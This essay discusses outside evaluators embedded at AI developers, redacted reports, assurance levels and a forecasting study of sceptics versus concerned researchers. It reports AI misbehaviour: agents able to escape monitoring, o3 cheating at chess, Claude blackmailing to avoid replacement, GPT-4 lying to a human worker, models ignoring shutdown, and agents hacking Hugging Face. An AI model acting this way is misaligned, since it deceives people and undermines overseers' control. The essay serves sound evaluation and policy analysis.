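METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer, unreleased models. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty. But METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News.

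METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk and added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

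The redactions matter most for predicting future progress. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as it got more information. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring 24 months of progress at the old rate. If it climbs steadily to four times the old rate, the year will bring 36 months, and if a bottleneck gradually slows it back to the old rate, the year will bring 18. Readers can examine the published benchmark trend, but they have little evidence about which scenario is most likely.

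Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many investors would be pleased to hear that its research had doubled in speed, so it did not necessarily want to hide the news. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where it stands against that policy. METR's finding therefore put some pressure on Anthropic to explain itself, even without most of the evidence.

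### The report OpenAI kept private

METR and Redwood had less freedom to publish when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the premises. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses that could let agents escape monitoring or security limits. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards.

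OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed beforehand that the public would get a broad summary, which came out in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose whether it had. OpenAI's engineers therefore learned a lot from the pilot, while outsiders learned that there had been weaknesses and that the company considered them fixed, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

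Hiding whether there were any redactions is harder to defend than withholding the details of an unfixed weakness. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20% of their reviews, and the developer always redacts part of those reports. It also redacts 30% of the others, for innocent reasons. If readers know whether a report has redactions, a redacted one should raise their estimate of a serious problem to

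$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.3}\approx 45\%,$$

and an unredacted one should lower it to zero. If they can't tell, their estimate stays at 20% for every report. These numbers are invented, but they show that readers can learn from the mere fact of a redaction. A developer that redacts for innocent reasons might dislike the suspicion this causes. It could reduce the suspicion by giving a category for each deletion.

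METR and Redwood expected more openness in future evaluations, and Apollo's agreement does provide more. OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and almost any damaging record at an AI company could plausibly involve one of these.

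### The argument for secrecy

Developers give commercial and safety reasons for these restrictions. The commercial reason is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, by accident or when they change jobs, and both companies want investors to value them in the trillions of dollars. On safety, McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off.

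Even people who don't care about Anthropic's profits should take the safety argument seriously. Anyone who fears rapid AI progress should not want every developer to learn the methods that produced it. But the same argument would justify hiding the most alarming evidence whenever progress is fastest, which is when the public most needs it. It also fits Anthropic's commercial interests so well that an outsider can't tell how much safety and commercial concerns each contributed to a particular redaction.

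METR tries to protect developers' secrets without giving developers control of its conclusions. METR (2026) describes limiting which researchers can read a given model's records and allowing access to most of its services only from approved devices. These precautions aren't perfect. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. In October, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Developers could still remove real trade secrets from a report.

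Developers have also discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The ban would reduce leaks, but it would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody with inside access could then easily compare the two, and each evaluator would depend more on one company.

A second team could read the full 100 pages in private, as Krewski's team did with confidential health records for the Health Effects Institute. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted report. Either approach would let someone other than METR check the evidence without publishing the methods. Congress would have more power, but a technical team would probably be better at spotting mistakes and less likely to leak.

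### How much assurance the agreements provide

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and his co-authors proposed in January 2026 can help compare these agreements. Level 1 is a limited test over a fixed period with restricted access. At Level 2, auditors see more private information and examine the company's practices as well as its models. Level 3 requires deeper and more continuous access, so auditors rely much less on what the company tells them. At Level 4, the audit's findings should be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

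METR's embedded team at Anthropic comes closest to Level 2 and has some features of Level 3. The team has ongoing access that covers the company's practices, and Anthropic can't veto what it publishes. But the team can't see how the models are designed, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR's study of Anthropic's pace falls between Levels 1 and 2, because it used rich private data about one question but relied on Anthropic to supply them.

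The summer pilot at OpenAI is Level 1 despite its deep access, because two people spent three weeks on one system. Transluce's six-week project and SecureBio's review of a single chapter are also Level 1. Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI, with access to training records and unreleased models, is a step towards Level 2, though the approved list of employees limits it. METR's new assessment at OpenAI is similar, with more freedom over method but only one training run to examine. Faculty's terms are too vague to place its work on the scale, and Goodfire's work is mostly technical help, which the scale isn't designed to rate.

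None of them is near Level 4. An evaluator that gets its records from the developer can't rule out that the developer kept some back, and a voluntary agreement gives it no way to force their release. Courts may eventually see more, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the lawsuit could also make OpenAI more cautious about what it lets evaluators write down.

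A higher level wouldn't make these evaluators any better at weighing risks against benefits, because all of them study either risk or the pace of progress. METR treated Anthropic's faster research as a source of danger, which it may well be, but the same acceleration could also lead to a new drug sooner. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could study what the company's unreleased models have contributed to medicine, or how much useful work its safeguards block, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked anyone to look into these questions.

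## Whether safety researchers and sceptics would accept the same findings

METR's researchers can now read records at Anthropic that the public can't. This access helps only if people believe METR, and someone who considers it alarmist, or too friendly with Anthropic, may not. An evaluation lab would have the same problem with readers who already disagree about catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, has tested how much such people can change one another's minds.

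### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree, to find out what evidence would change their minds. Half of the 22 participants were sceptical about AI risk and half were concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts. In a 2022 tournament, all 11 had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded the study, recommended many of them. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between them doesn't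 show how divided experts or the public are.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe could be extinction, or a collapse in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion for at least a million years. Participants argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

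| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Outside events contributed to even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited how governments and the public responded after OpenAI released GPT-4, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

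Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be hard and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. The concerned group stressed that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to align it, and that companies had reasons to rush. They also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

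The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. A lab that reported only on extinction by 2100 would be focusing on the question that divides the groups most.

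Whether AI is worth its risks can depend on this difference. In Charles Jones's model, someone with risk aversion of 2 should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth. The median sceptic should therefore use AI, and the median concerned participant should not. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29% and both should use it.

### What would have changed their minds

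The organisers and participants thought of about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how high that risk would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out what the risk would have to be if the event didn't happen.

They used these numbers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect to learn from the answer. If $U$ is an existential catastrophe and $C$ is the event, the formula is

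$$P(C)\,D\big(P(U\mid C),P(U)\big)+P(\neg C)\,D\big(P(U\mid \neg C),P(U)\big),$$

where

$$D(a,b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

measures how far a new estimate $a$ is from the old estimate $b$. In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The answer would give her about 2% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That may sound useless, but few questions did better for the concerned group.

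For the concerned participants, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates by 2030. The median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6% if the researchers did this and raise it to 32% if they didn't. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in either case. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1%.

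Each group would therefore learn most when experts on its own side changed their minds. This can be reasonable, because a trusted expert who changes their mind has probably seen something surprising. But it means that sceptics could ignore the findings of a lab staffed entirely by alignment researchers, whether those findings were reassuring or alarming.

Some facts that people often argue about made little difference. The median participant in each group wouldn't change their view of the risk if the American economy grew by more than 4% a year or if a law required companies to test AI. But if the world economy grew by 15% in a single year before 2070, ten participants would think a catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four would see no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming,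 so proof of enormous benefits wouldn't settle the argument about risk.

### How much one answer could narrow the gap

Two people can both learn from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each answer would reduce disagreement. By this measure, the best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The table shows the answers of one sceptic and one concerned participant, using the study's aliases.

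| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe at present | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators conclude this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To get a single probability for the event, the organisers multiplied Blake's odds by Yael's and took the square root:

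$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times\frac{0.315}{0.685}}\approx 0.285.$$

Odds of 0.285 correspond to a probability of about 22.2%. The expected gap after the answer is then

$$0.222\times30.3+0.778\times19.2\approx 21.7,$$

or about one point less than at present. On the logarithmic scale that the study used, the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

The gap between Blake and Yael narrows only if evaluators don't find these abilities. If they do, both become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises more, which widens the gap. A lab could therefore publish a finding that everyone accepts and still leave people more divided.

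Sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So sceptics who expect the next five years of evidence to change their minds little aren't necessarily being stubborn. But they should change their minds a lot if something they consider very unlikely happens. The median sceptic gave METR's possible finding a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold if it came true.

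### The dispute over staged tests

The sceptics wanted demonstrations of danger rather than theory. Many researchers have tried to provide them by staging tests for "scheming", which is when a model secretly pursues goals its operators don't share. In July 2025 a team at Britain's AI Security Institute argued that much of this work was too weak to show whether models scheme.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

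Summerfield's team thinks AI researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes. In a well-known case, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the web on the model's behalf.

Other studies lack a proper comparison. In one, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted an unexpected chess move as a possible attempt to cheat, although it could have been a bad move. Summerfield's team still accepts that study's claim that OpenAI's o3 often cheated, because o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

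The researchers also criticise unclear theories and exaggerated conclusions. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may sometimes ignore the shutdown. It might be just as inconsistent if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, but nobody would consider that evidence of a threat to humanity. A model that can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations doesn't necessarily know when it is being tested, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is.

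People who already doubted the danger welcomed the criticism. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said it showed "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". But Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better methods because they took the risks seriously. They had also written that some studies already met high standards.

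Sacks had also attacked an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair unless he called off plans to replace it. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that his team had deliberately closed off harmless options. For example, when a model planned to email the chief executive, they wrote into the scenario that he was on a plane. Lynch wanted to show people what the risks look like, and he pointed out that the model could always have accepted its replacement. His co-author Evan Hubinger said the team had made it very clear that the experiment was a stress test, not normal use.

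Lynch's defence holds for the claim that a model can blackmail someone under pressure, which is close to a hazard assessment, but not for any claim about how often models would do so. Harry Mayne, a researcher at Oxford, considers frightening demonstrations a valid way to persuade policymakers but wants researchers to keep them separate from scientific measurement. A sceptic and a safety researcher could probably both accept the blackmail result if its headline were limited to what was possible.

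The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as staged. Nobody wrote a scenario to lead OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, and AISI counted how many of its 122 runs went wrong, as its researchers had recommended the year before. But these agents were taking hacking tests with some safeguards turned off, and neither case had a comparison group. A sceptic can still reasonably ask what the same models do in ordinary work.

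### Suspicion from both directions

Some people distrust evaluators for depending on developers' goodwill. METR admits that this dependence affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack. Others distrust evaluators because they think evaluators already believe AI is dangerous.

Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes both accusations. Relying on the New York Post, it links METR to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long made preventing AI catastrophe a priority. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, reportedly had close ties to the movement at university. METR also grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

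These ties are a reason to check METR's work, but Blaze Media gives no example of a finding distorted as a result. The two accusations also imply opposite mistakes, since friendship with Amodei should make METR too lenient towards Anthropic and fear of AI should make it too harsh.

METR's published work partly answers both. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was low, which an organisation determined to spread alarm might not have done. It later found that Anthropic had publicly understated how fast its research was accelerating. Two findings can't prove METR is unbiased, and someone can think one model is safe while being very worried about its successors.

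A critic of effective altruism could object to the forecasting study, too. Open Philanthropy chose many of the concerned participants, and the sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky. According to Blaze Media, Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. The reading doesn't seem to have persuaded the sceptics, though, since their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

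STABL makes a milder complaint, that researchers of self-improving AI share the same assumptions. Its founders credit those most worried about superintelligence with seeing early that the subject needed study. Self-selection can produce a one-sided field even if everyone reasons well. Suppose 100 people study the same evidence, and 20 conclude that AI is very dangerous. If half of those 20 go into AI safety but only 5% of the other 80 do, the field will have ten worried people and four unworried ones. About 71% of the field will then be worried, compared with 20% of everyone who studied the evidence.

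### Mixed teams

The lab could hire people from both sides, but the forecasting study suggests that this won't produce agreement about the probability of catastrophe, at least not in eight weeks. Experience in other fields is a little more encouraging. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds.

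A team of safety researchers and sceptics can be useful even if its members disagree, because readers may trust a result more if someone they respect has checked it. For example, critics of the air-pollution studies helped oversee the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis. An AI evaluation lab could have a superforecaster and an alignment researcher both sign its account of what a test found, even if they draw different conclusions about extinction.

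The lab would have to choose the two sides carefully. STABL points out that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics share the belief that superintelligence would sweep aside the obstacles that slow social change. A team that paired one such executive with one such critic would look balanced, but neither would have much reason to test that belief.

### Criteria fixed in advance

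Before running a test, the two sides could also agree on what each result would mean. For example, they might agree to compare how often a model ignores an order to shut down with how often it ignores its orders in the dessert test. If it ignored the shutdown order in 30 of 100 runs and the dessert orders in 28 of 100, confusion over conflicting instructions would be the likely explanation. If it ignored the dessert orders in only five, both sides would have to accept that something about the shutdown mattered. According to Transformer, AISI's researchers have started to write down their hypotheses before designing experiments.

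Agreeing on the wording of a question is hard. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on the LessWrong forum was unsure what the institute's best question required. Avoiding being switched off could mean only that a model starts a new copy whenever someone stops an old one, or it could mean that the model breaks into secure computing clusters and runs across them, which is much harder.

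The attack on Hugging Face doesn't clearly meet either version, since the company locked the agents out within days. But it may have settled another of the study's questions, whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The study's list of such behaviour includes hacking without human direction, and OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the agents. The median sceptic had put the chance of a developer making such an attempt by 2030 at 5%, and the median concerned participant had put it at 30%.

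A concerned participant could say that the event has happened and put the risk at 30%, the group's median answer for that case. A sceptic could reply that locking a model away doesn't count as disabling it, or that agents in a hacking test were doing roughly what people had told them to. The two sides could disagree about whether the event met the criteria, even though the criteria had been public for about two years before the attack.

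Somebody therefore has to judge unclear cases. In the study, the two sides would recommend equal numbers of judges for a question on AI regulation, but the concerned side would choose the whole panel for a question on whether anyone had solved alignment. That may partly explain why a positive answer to the alignment question wouldn't have moved the median sceptic. A lab should have each side recommend the same number of judges and appoint the panel before the test.

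Agreeing on a test in advance can also make it less useful. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that an experiment acceptable to every side may test only a minor part of each theory. A safety researcher and a sceptic could easily agree to test whether a model follows shutdown orders in a simple game, but the result would matter little to either of them.

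### Published minority opinions

When a mixed team can't agree, it can let the minority explain why. The forecasting study did something similar by publishing individual estimates and reasons under aliases. Unlike the medians, the individual estimates show that the two groups' ranges almost touched at the end, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

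A lab can also use the individual reasons to decide what to test next. A sceptic with the alias James didn't think METR's possible finding would necessarily mean disaster, because a model might have all three abilities "only barely" and people would probably respond by improving safety. A lab could then measure how long a model survives once a competent security team tries to remove it. If James had only voted no, nobody would have known that this measurement might change his mind.

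Opponents can quote a minority opinion selectively, as Sacks did with AISI's criticism of scheming studies. A lab can't prevent this, but it could ask each dissenter to begin by stating their own estimate of the risk and what evidence would change it. Someone who objected to a test's method but still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would then be harder to portray as seeing no danger.
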